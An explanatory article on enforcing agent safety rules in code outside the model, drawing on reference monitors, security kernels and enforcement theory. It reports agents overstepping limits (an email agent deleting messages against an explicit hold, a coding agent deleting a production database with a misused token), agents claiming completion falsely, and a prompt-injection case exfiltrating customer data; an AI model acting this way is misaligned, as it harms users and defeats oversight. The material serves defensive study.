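# Which Safety Checks Should Sit Outside a Language Model's Output

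## What does it mean for a check to sit outside a model's output?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A safety check sits outside the model's output when something other than that text decides whether an action may go ahead or whether a statement is true. This is usually ordinary software, such as a server that refuses a request or a few lines of code that read a database. Where to put these checks now matters in practice because companies connect language models to booking systems, payment systems and their own engineers' computers, where a mistake changes records or moves money.

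### How text becomes an action

A language model outputs only tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions. The harness is the ordinary software that connects them. It passes input to the model, reads its output and runs the tools.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model each tool's name and the inputs it takes. After reading the user's message, the model may write a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. The harness extracts those arguments, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then either makes another call or gives a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, the code runs on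 Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's, but the model still only writes the request.

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent can look up bookings, cancel them and pay refunds. When a passenger asks to cancel, the model writes a call to the cancellation tool with the booking code as its argument. The booking doesn't change until the harness passes the call to the tool and the tool writes the new status into the airline's database. Before the harness passes the call on, code outside the model can read it, consult the records and block it. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, the Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker argues that because running a model has no effect on the world until a tool acts, the way to control an agent's effects is to put a layer around it that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them.

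### Where a rule can live

Suppose the airline forbids cancelling a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking. The easiest place to put that rule is the prompt, the text that the operator gives the model before the conversation. The model then has to read and apply the rule along with the rest of the prompt. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline agent of this kind. The model was instructed to follow a policy document, but its tools would carry out any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the policy forbade.

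If the airline asks the model to confirm that it has complied, either before it acts or in its closing message, the same process that may have misapplied the rule also produces the confirmation. In the failures Reddy and colleagues describe, the agent could report the task complete while the database was wrong.

A second model can review the first. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a separate classifier model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on several paid plans start in this mode by default, so review by a second model is already routine.

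Either the harness or the tool can enforce the rule in code. The harness can run a gate, a check that allows or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs. In the tool, the cancellation function can reject an ineligible fare regardless of what calls it. Claude Code has rules of the first kind, which allow, deny or ask the user about particular tool calls. Anthropic explains that instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts but don't affect what the harness permits. A user also cannot change the permission mode by asking the model in chat.

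The operating system sits below the harness, and a check there can work where a check on the text of a command fails. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. The rule misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Similarly, a rule that stops the agent's own file tools from reading a secret file doesn't stop a Python script from opening it. An operating-system sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a process can reach, however the command is worded, and any process the command starts inherits the same limits. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish two questions for any permission system, which are what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have separate settings for each.

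Finally, the rule can run on a separate machine. In the cloud arrangement that Brooker describes, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose network sends traffic only to a gateway, which holds both the tools and the policy. One sample policy permits a refund when the amount is below 500. Another, which Brooker states in words, limits a refund to the original purchase price and allows one per order. The call contains the amount needed for the first policy, but the price and refund history needed for the second must come from the airline's records. Keeping secrets away from the agent also protects them. Simon Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be extracted from it by a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

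### Deterministic is one thing, independent is another

Checks in code are useful because they are deterministic, meaning they always give the same verdict for the same inputs, and because a person can read the code to see which inputs they will refuse. A model's verdict is statistical and depends on patterns from training that nobody can list in advance. Choosing the most probable token every time (a "temperature" of zero) does not guarantee the same result each time. Reddy and colleagues ran their main experiment that way, and the agent still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others.

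A check can also be separate from the thing it checks, which is a different property. A check that a model runs on itself lacks this separation because it shares the model's inputs, its misreadings and whatever has misled it. A check can have either property, both or neither.

| Check on the airline agent | Deterministic? | Separate from the agent's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | No | No |
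| The model's statement that it complied | No | No |
| A second model that reviews the call | No | Yes |
| A script the model wrote and nobody reviewed | Yes | No |
| Reviewed code in the harness or the tool | Yes | Yes, if the agent cannot alter it |
| Limits in the operating system or on another machine | Yes | Yes, if the agent cannot alter them |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends the two properties separately. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* first says that an independent system that inspects the model's output is preferable to instructions in the prompt. A second model could be that system. The requirement is stricter for critical controls such as authorisation, which must operate in a "deterministic, auditable manner", so a second model does not qualify.

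The fourth row of the table is easier to overlook. Suppose the airline asks the agent's model to write the function that tests whether a fare is eligible, and installs it unread. The function will behave identically every time, but if the model has misunderstood the 24-hour rule, the function will contain the same mistake and the gate will approve the cancellations it was meant to stop. Having a person review the function makes the check somewhat more independent of the model, as does controlling when the model writes the rules and what it has seen by then. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which one model, the Policy-LLM, supplies a policy at the start of a task and a monitor then applies it without calling any model. If the agent proposes an action that no rule covers, the monitor refers the decision to the user. Asking the Policy-LLM for a new rule at that point would in effect let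 the model that plans the actions control the policy. Involving the user prevents this, but it doesn't correct a policy that was wrong from the start.

### Preventing an action and establishing a fact

One of the two jobs a check can do is enforcement, which means preventing a forbidden action before it takes effect. When the airline agent proposes to cancel a basic economy ticket, a gate reads the fare and the time of booking from the reservation record. It finds that 30 hours have passed since booking and rejects the call, so the booking stays the same.

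Verification determines whether a claim about an action or a result is true. If the agent tells the passenger that it has cancelled the booking and paid the refund, code can verify this by reading the reservation and the payment ledger, regardless of how confident the message sounds. *τ-Bench*, a benchmark with a simulated airline and shop, grades agents the same way, by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in.

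Verification after the fact can come too late. A wrong status in the airline's own database is usually repairable, but *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, points out that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent. A refund to a stranger's account is one example. The two jobs also depend on each other, since the gate is only as reliable as the facts it uses. If it took the booking time from the passenger's message instead of the record, and the message was wrong, it would apply the rule to the wrong time.

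### The reference monitor

Computer security had to deal with untrustworthy programs long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, examined the problem of people with different security clearances who share one computer and can write programs for it. The study assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious, so the defence had to hold whatever the user's program attempted.

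Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the airline's grid, the row for an agent acting for one passenger would allow it to read that passenger's booking, and the cells for everyone else's bookings would be empty.

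Anderson set three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

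The study then examined a commercial system, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system, and found that it failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the supervisor is counted as the check, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

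The same fault is easy to build into an agent. If the airline puts a careful gate on the cancellation tool but also gives the agent a general-purpose database tool, the agent can bypass the gate by writing "cancelled" directly into the record.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence for agents. Several recent designs use Anderson's term, but they do not all meet its requirements in the same way. *Kairos* places its monitor on the host computer, where all input and output passes, so the monitor is always invoked. *Kairos* assumes that the monitor is small and tamper-proof.

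### What the guarantee rests on

The trusted base of a system is the set of parts whose failure would break the system's guarantee. A part is "trusted" in this sense if the guarantee depends on it, whether or not the part is reliable. The strongest reason to put a check outside the model is that this removes the model from the trusted base, so the rule holds whatever tokens the model outputs. If the only check is a second language model, that model becomes part of the trusted base.

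The base is still larger than the check. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core carries computer-checked proofs. The agent can propose calls, but it cannot change the policy or issue approvals. Someone must still prevent changes to the monitor and to the path that carries calls to the tools. The proofs also don't help if a compromised directory supplies a wrong address, because the monitor will correctly apply its rule to the wrong value. Nor can any monitor enforce a rule that nobody wrote. Anderson left similar things outside the concept, including user identification and the physical protection of the machine. For the airline, even a flawless gate will cancel the wrong passenger's booking if the login system has mistaken one passenger for another.

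Configuration belongs in the base as well. Claude Code's deny rules apply in every permission mode, but Anthropic notes that a user-installed add-on, called a mod, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no centrally managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login.

### Four older principles

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers, and four of them apply directly to agents. One of these, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, which makes reusing the result of an earlier check suspect. For example, a ticket that could be cancelled when the conversation began may have passed its 24-hour limit by the time the passenger decides.

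Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job requires. OWASP applies this to agents by recommending separate agents, each with minimal access, when tasks need different levels of access. An airline agent that answers questions about baggage doesn't need a refund tool.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses unless a rule grants permission. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. This default makes the designer's mistakes easier to notice, because users complain when something legitimate is refused, whereas in a system that permits by default, a harmful action the designer forgot to forbid may go unnoticed for months. If the check itself breaks, it can fail closed and refuse the action, or fail open and let it through. Reddy and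 colleagues chose to fail open so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success but much harder to defend when the action is a payment.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use rarely exercises the forbidden paths, so a flaw in a protection mechanism can go unnoticed for years, and people have to find it by reading the code. Smith judged in 2012 that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on. Those two principles are close to Anderson's requirements that a monitor be small enough to analyse and impossible to bypass. Engineers of certified software for aircraft, cars, process plants and nuclear reactors meet the same need by separating a control from the component it constrains.

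## Why is an instruction to the model not enough to enforce a rule?

A rule in the prompt can make a forbidden tool call much less likely, but if the model writes the call anyway, the instruction cannot stop the tool from running it. The practical case for gates therefore depends on how often models break the rules in their prompts and whether anyone can predict when they will.

### The same request can get different answers

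*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested three models on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. The baseline agents had the airline's policy in their prompt but no extra layer to enforce it. Each model attempted every task four times at a temperature of zero. The table gives the share of tasks each model got right all four times.

| Model | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks where the agent should refuse | 26 tasks where the agent should make a change |
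|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 96% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 75% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 75% | 19% |

The middle column shows the results for the 24 forbidden requests. Sonnet 4.6 failed at least once on only one of them, while the other two models each failed at least once on six. Most of the remaining failures came on permitted changes, where the agent first had to complete steps such as getting the passenger's confirmation.

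Some of the inconsistency comes from the policy, not the models. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on ambiguous policy text. For example, the policy bars flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and it doesn't say whether they may change flights after upgrading. But ambiguity explains only a small part of the failures. When Cao removed the seven tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 60.0% to 64.5%, and the rates of two other models rose by less than one percentage point.

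Newer models can also vary a lot between runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models 30 engineering problems, each with a flaw that made it unsolvable. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. Either the model behind the name had changed, or its results normally vary more than they did in the first three runs. The experiment didn't test whether models obey a policy, but an operator who relies on a prompt faces the same uncertainty about what the model will do next month.

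Even a small failure rate produces many failures over enough requests. If an airline's agent correctly refuses 99.9% of forbidden cancellations and receives 100,000 such requests, it will carry out about 100 of them. Passengers can also repeat a refused request. If the agent refuses with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, it refuses k times in a row with probability p^k. At p = 0.99, a passenger who asks 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting the forbidden cancellation. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but asking again gains nothing against a deterministic gate.

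### A rule can drop out of a long session

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, many agents use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. If the summary omits a rule, the model can no longer read it.

This is how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, explained an incident in February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Yue had asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it began deleting messages after Yue connected it to her much larger main inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a message in which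 Yue told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes. Fortune (2026) also covered the incident.

TechBriefly reported that more than 200 emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The cause isn't fully settled either. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

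A harness that holds every deletion until the owner approves it would have prevented the loss. The developer Patrick Lambert built one for a personal assistant and described it in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026). His harness treats a tool as able to change data unless the tool's description marks it as read-only. When the model calls such a tool, the harness displays a confirmation box and runs only the exact call that the owner approves, within ten minutes. Compaction can't remove this rule because it was never in the model's context. Yue also needed a stop control that ended the agent's processes directly, because her commands to stop were only more text in the model's input.

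A model can also break a rule that is still in its context. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) examined long conversations in which users put pressure on a constraint, and measured how often the model could restate the constraint but had violated it. With a Claude Opus model as judge, the rate was 8% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it was 42% and 99%, respectively. The exact rates mean little because the judges disagree so much, but the effect appeared in both models with either judge.

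Even a history of correct decisions can make a model more likely to break a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that violations rose by 9 to 48 percentage points in seven models when the context already contained several proper approvals. The experiment covered only small models that can run on a user's own device. In the airline's case, the equivalent would be an agent that handles ten eligible cancellations and then approves an ineligible one that looks similar.

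### Instructions and data share one channel

The operator's instructions, a retrieved document and the result of a tool call all reach a language model in a single stream of tokens, as an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly explains. Labels can mark where each piece came from, but the model has to learn to respect them. It has no equivalent of the hardware that confines each program on a computer to its own area of memory.

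This makes prompt injection possible, where text a model reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. The O'Reilly article describes a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. An attacker could write instructions in the description field of a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent also followed the attacker's instructions and sent customer data to an outside server.

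In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that models often gave an operator's prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. OpenAI now trains its models to put system messages first, then developers, then users, then the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), who work on this training at OpenAI, point out that it is difficult because conflicts between instructions can be subtle and a model can learn the shortcut of refusing too much.

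McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*, running each scenario five times. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the operator's prompt 84.6% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it, and kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time when a tool's output contained a conflicting instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool output, while Qwen 3 235B resisted about 5%.

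The wording of a rule made a large difference to compliance. On a matched set of direct conflicts, compliance averaged 78.3% when the rule was stated plainly and 93.2% after McCauley and colleagues added clauses such as a warning to ignore attempts to override it. Even so, models followed a rule forbidding all tool calls in only 53.2% of the direct conflicts that tested it. A harness can enforce that rule completely by giving the model no tools.

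Benchmarks with fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try again and change the attack. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, an injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In 2025 Nasr and co-authors found that attackers who adapted to their target defeated most of 12 published defences (described in Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026).

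### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The theorem is narrower than the announcement suggests. It also doesn't support the distinction in Waxell's *53% of Orgs*, a blog post from a company that sells enforcement software, which concluded from the proof that rules in prompts must fail while enforcement outside the model can hold.

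Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with the set of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because an attacker can always add harmless words to a forbidden prompt. Vassilev then defines a checker, which receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev's theorem is that every checker will fail to accept some true statement about the forbidden prompts, whatever the proof.

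The statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number of bits. For any n, this is true of infinitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each prints at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could confirm such a statement for arbitrarily large n. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a pair, and prints the prompt from that pair. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for the rest, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. It would print a prompt that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

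Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter that refused every message would be useless, but it would block every adversarial prompt. The proof also relies on a program that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it assumes that software can identify them. A second theorem, which covers real models with finite context windows, uses the same kind of statement. There is strong evidence that attackers will keep finding ways past a fixed filter, but it comes from experience with attacks rather than from these theorems.

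Vassilev's definition of guardrails covers code outside the model as well as prompts, since it includes approval workflows, policy engines and safety interlocks. No prompt can get past a gate that limits refunds to 500, because the gate only compares two numbers and doesn't interpret the prompt. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

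Code outside the model has mathematical limits when it must judge other code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides whether a program written by an AI assistant may run. If every approval needs evidence that a machine can check, no finite rulebook can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Whether this program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven. The gatekeeper can still block every unsafe program if it approves only those it can show to be safe, but it will also refuse some harmless ones. A call that cancels one booking is far easier to judge, because the operation's effect is known in advance.

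### Following the rule with the wrong facts

A model that follows its instructions perfectly can still break a rule if it is wrong about the facts. A passenger might write that he bought his basic economy ticket this morning, or that a supervisor has already approved the refund, and the model can't tell from the message whether this is true. Models that follow instructions better don't necessarily make fewer of these mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

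Sometimes the model can't see the fact that determines whether an action is allowed, because it isn't in the conversation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 300 risky cases of this kind. Putting the policy in the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7%, but 122 violations remained. Better wording can make a model more cautious, but someone still has to look up the missing fact.

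A coding agent's false assumption contributed to the loss of PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry). PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database and its backups, and both were deleted in nine seconds.

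PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless explicitly asked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The quoted rule mentions only commands for git, the software that tracks versions of code, but the agent had sent a request to Railway. It is therefore debatable whether the rule covered the deletion, which is a common problem with rules written in ordinary language.

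Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. If Railway had limited the token to domains, its server would have rejected the deletion request regardless of the agent's reasoning. A delay would have made the deletion reversible. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company's website already held deletions for 48 hours, and after the incident Railway (2026) applied the same delay to requests from programs. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full. Lambert argues that a harness holding every write for approval would have stopped both this incident and Yue's. In the PocketOS case, that is true only if the harness also covers shell commands, because the agent used a general-purpose command for sending web requests rather than a dedicated deletion tool.

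### What instructions do better

Models have become much better at following instructions. In 2024, according to Shankaran, GPT-4o completed fewer than 25% of τ-Bench's retail tasks correctly in all eight attempts. *Business Arena* (2026) put newer models in charge of a simulated online business and fined them for trading without the required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 received no fines, while two weaker models averaged about 17 and 23 violations. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes lost track of existing limits when a user gave new instructions during a task, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handles this better. An operator with a strong model and a well-written prompt may see no violations for a long time.

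Even after n independent trials without a failure, the data are consistent at the 95% level with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, and they are even weaker evidence about situations they didn't include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says of its own alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a single failure could do. An airline might accept it for a rule about offering seat upgrades, but not for one about refunds to strangers' accounts.

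Instructions can also cover situations that the programmer never thought of. Crane didn't know that the domain token could delete volumes, so PocketOS had no reason to write a gate against that use, but a general instruction to ask before doing anything destructive would still apply. A gate can be as broad only if it blocks everything it wasn't written to allow, which also blocks legitimate work.

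Many rules depend on what people say to each other. Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance or whether the passenger agreed after seeing a full summary. Code that reads only the arguments of a tool call can't check whether these steps happened. Rules about tone are even harder to express in code, and Lambert recommends using prompts for style guides but not for controlling anything that could delete a database. The O'Reilly article gives the example of judging whether an email is a phishing attempt, which has no fixed set of fields for code to check. It recommends leaving such decisions to the model but limiting the harm from mistakes by making the resulting actions reversible and requiring human review of the most consequential ones.

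## Which rules can code decide?

Many rules for agents fall between a numerical refund limit and a rule about tone. The theory for sorting them is older than language models. It began when computer scientists asked what a small piece of code can guarantee about a large system that nobody can fully check.

### What a small kernel can guarantee

A security kernel is a small program that implements Anderson's reference monitor. In *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), John Rushby of SRI International asked whether the same structure could prevent accidents as well as leaks. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A fault of commission is an action the system should not have taken, such as cancelling a ticket the fare rules protect. A fault of omission is a failure to act, such as not paying a refund the airline owes.

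A kernel can guarantee only that the programs above it won't do certain things, because it influences them by withholding operations, as Rushby explained in *Critical System Properties* (1993). If the kernel has no operation for sending a file to an outside address, and no other route exists, no program above it can send the file there. But withholding operations can't make a program do something useful. A kernel can enforce an order of steps, such as "ready, aim, fire", without ensuring that the program responsible for aiming does it well.

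Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out Rushby's argument formally. Let P be a statement that should always be true of the system. To show that a kernel maintains P, its designer generally has to prove:

∀α ∈ op*, P(α)

Here op stands for any operation, inside or outside the kernel, op* is the set of all finite sequences of operations, and α is one of those sequences. The formula means that P holds after every possible sequence, including any that a faulty or malicious program might run. The proof therefore does not depend on the rest of the software working correctly. The kernel must also control every variable in P, because it cannot guarantee P if other programs can change those variables.

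The airline's refunds show how such a proof works. For one booking, let C be the price paid and R the total refunded so far, and let P be the statement R ≤ C. The kernel's refund operation takes an amount x. If x is positive and R + x ≤ C, it pays x and adds x to R. Otherwise it refuses. R starts at zero, so P holds at the start. Every refund that goes through leaves R no greater than C, and operations outside the kernel cannot change either number. By induction, P holds after any number of steps in any order. If an agent tries to pay ten refunds of 50 on a ticket that cost 200, the kernel pays the first four and refuses the rest, whereas a per-call limit of 50 or more would allow all ten.

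The proof no longer applies if the agent has another tool that can edit the price, or if staff pay refunds through a second system that doesn't update R. It also assumes the code checks and records each refund in a single step. If two refund calls arrive together and the code checks both before it records either, both can pass because each is compared with the old total.

Now let P be "every passenger who is owed a refund has received it." In one sequence in op*, a passenger becomes entitled to a refund and the agent then does nothing. P is false after that sequence, and the kernel can't make it true by refusing anything.

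Researchers now use computers to prove statements of Rushby's kind for AI agents. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy of 24 rules, with many lists of exceptions, and proves that seven safety conditions hold after every finite sequence of actions that the policy allows. A language model helps write the proof, but Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts it only if every step is valid, so the model's mistakes can't get a false theorem accepted.

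### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann tested Rushby's idea on the software that controls traffic lights. A controller's source code can exceed 10 megabytes, because it must handle road sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles. Ammann's kernel is a small part of that software, and every change to a light has to go through it. It turns a light green only when all conflicting directions have been red for a set time. It turns a light red only after a set time on yellow.

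Traffic engineers set the yellow and all-red times for each direction. Suppose one direction needs 4 seconds of yellow followed by 2 seconds in which all the lights are red. A conflicting green must then start at least 6 seconds after that direction's green ends. Now suppose a bug in the controller shortens this gap to 5 seconds.

Traffic lights already have a hardware device outside the controller, the Malfunction Management Unit, which forces the lights into a safe flashing mode when it detects a dangerous condition. But it applies the same 2.6-second minimum at every intersection, so it accepts the unsafe 5 seconds. The minimum has to be low because drivers would not tolerate long delays everywhere. The kernel inside the controller has the settings for this direction, so it rejects the change.

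The outer unit is still needed alongside the kernel because a short circuit can light two conflicting greens even when the controller has sent the right commands. The outer unit detects this because it monitors the signals themselves. A check further out is harder for a fault in the controller to corrupt, but it has less information about what is safe in a particular case. The airline faces the same trade-off. Its harness can look up a fare of 200 and reject a refund of 300. A bank that limits each refund to 500 would pay the 300 because it has no fare records, but its limit still holds if someone has tampered with the harness.

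Ammann also replayed a faulty controller program that Leveson, Cha and Shimeall had published in 1991. At one point the program turned the north–south light straight from green to red. The kernel would have rejected that step because the light had not turned yellow first.

The kernel omits some rules by design. It doesn't enforce the traffic standard's minimum time for green, because ending a green early isn't a safety failure and the controller sometimes has to do it to let an emergency vehicle through. The kernel also does nothing about a controller that leaves every light red forever, which would be useless to drivers but breaks none of the kernel's rules. A mistake in the specification could cause this. While working on the proofs, Ammann found that the specification needed to say that no direction conflicts with itself, because a direction that did could never get a green light.

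### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), extended the analysis to any mechanism that watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Kernels and firewalls belong to this class, and so does a gate that halts an agent. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that this restricts the policies it can enforce in three ways:

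- The policy must judge each run on its own. A ban on leaking information doesn't qualify, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on whether the output would have been different if the secret had been.
- Once a partial run breaks the policy, nothing that follows can repair it. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will put it right.
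- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, whether or not anyone is in danger. A liveness property is a rule that some good thing eventually happens, and no monitor of this kind can enforce one. The good thing could still happen later, so the monitor can never establish that the program has broken the rule.

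One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. An operator could use the same rule to stop an agent from emailing anyone after it opens a confidential record. The hard part is defining "send", because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule holds only if the monitor detects them all.

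A rule against sending messages after reading a file can also stand in for a ban on leaks, which a monitor can't enforce exactly. The rule blocks more than it needs to, since most such messages reveal nothing secret. But a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any looser policy that the stricter one implies. Stricter policies make the system less useful, and in the extreme case the monitor forbids everything.

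In another example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a gate could prevent the airline's agent from closing a case before paying the refund, but the gate can't make the agent pay.

Adding a deadline to a rule lets a monitor detect a violation, but not necessarily prevent it. "The airline pays within seven days" is a safety property because the airline has definitely broken it once seven days pass without payment, but no monitor can stop the days from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The paper shows that a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block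 the logins. It can't enforce a requirement to deliver something within three time units of a request, because there is no action it can block to prevent the violation.

*VIGIL* (2026) applies this theory to agents' tool calls. Its monitor checks rules against the record of the whole run rather than against each call alone. Because the record is finite, the monitor can translate a rule about the order of events into a logical formula that a standard solver can decide.

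### Holding back actions and adding new ones

Schneider's analysis centred on monitors that can only stop a program. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also change the sequence of actions. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. In each case, the resulting actions must obey the policy, and the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it.

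The gain depends on whether the monitor can delay actions. If the program may attempt any actions in any order, and the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before considering the next, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. If it can hold actions back and release them later, it can enforce any property of finite runs, provided that an algorithm can decide whether a run complies.

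Ligatti and colleagues describe a market where anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples, before or after taking them. A customer who takes apples first breaks the rule until they pay, so the rule isn't a safety property. The edit automaton holds back the "take" until the matching "pay" arrives, then releases both together. If the customer does something else instead of paying, the automaton issues a warning and abandons the transaction.

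The airline could handle cancellations the same way, holding each one until the agent has also requested the refund and then carrying out both. No passenger would lose a booking without getting the refund. But delaying an action in an interactive program can change what the program does. An agent often needs the result of one tool call before it can write the next, so the harness would have to return a provisional result. And if the agent never requests the refund, the passenger still has a booking they wanted to cancel.

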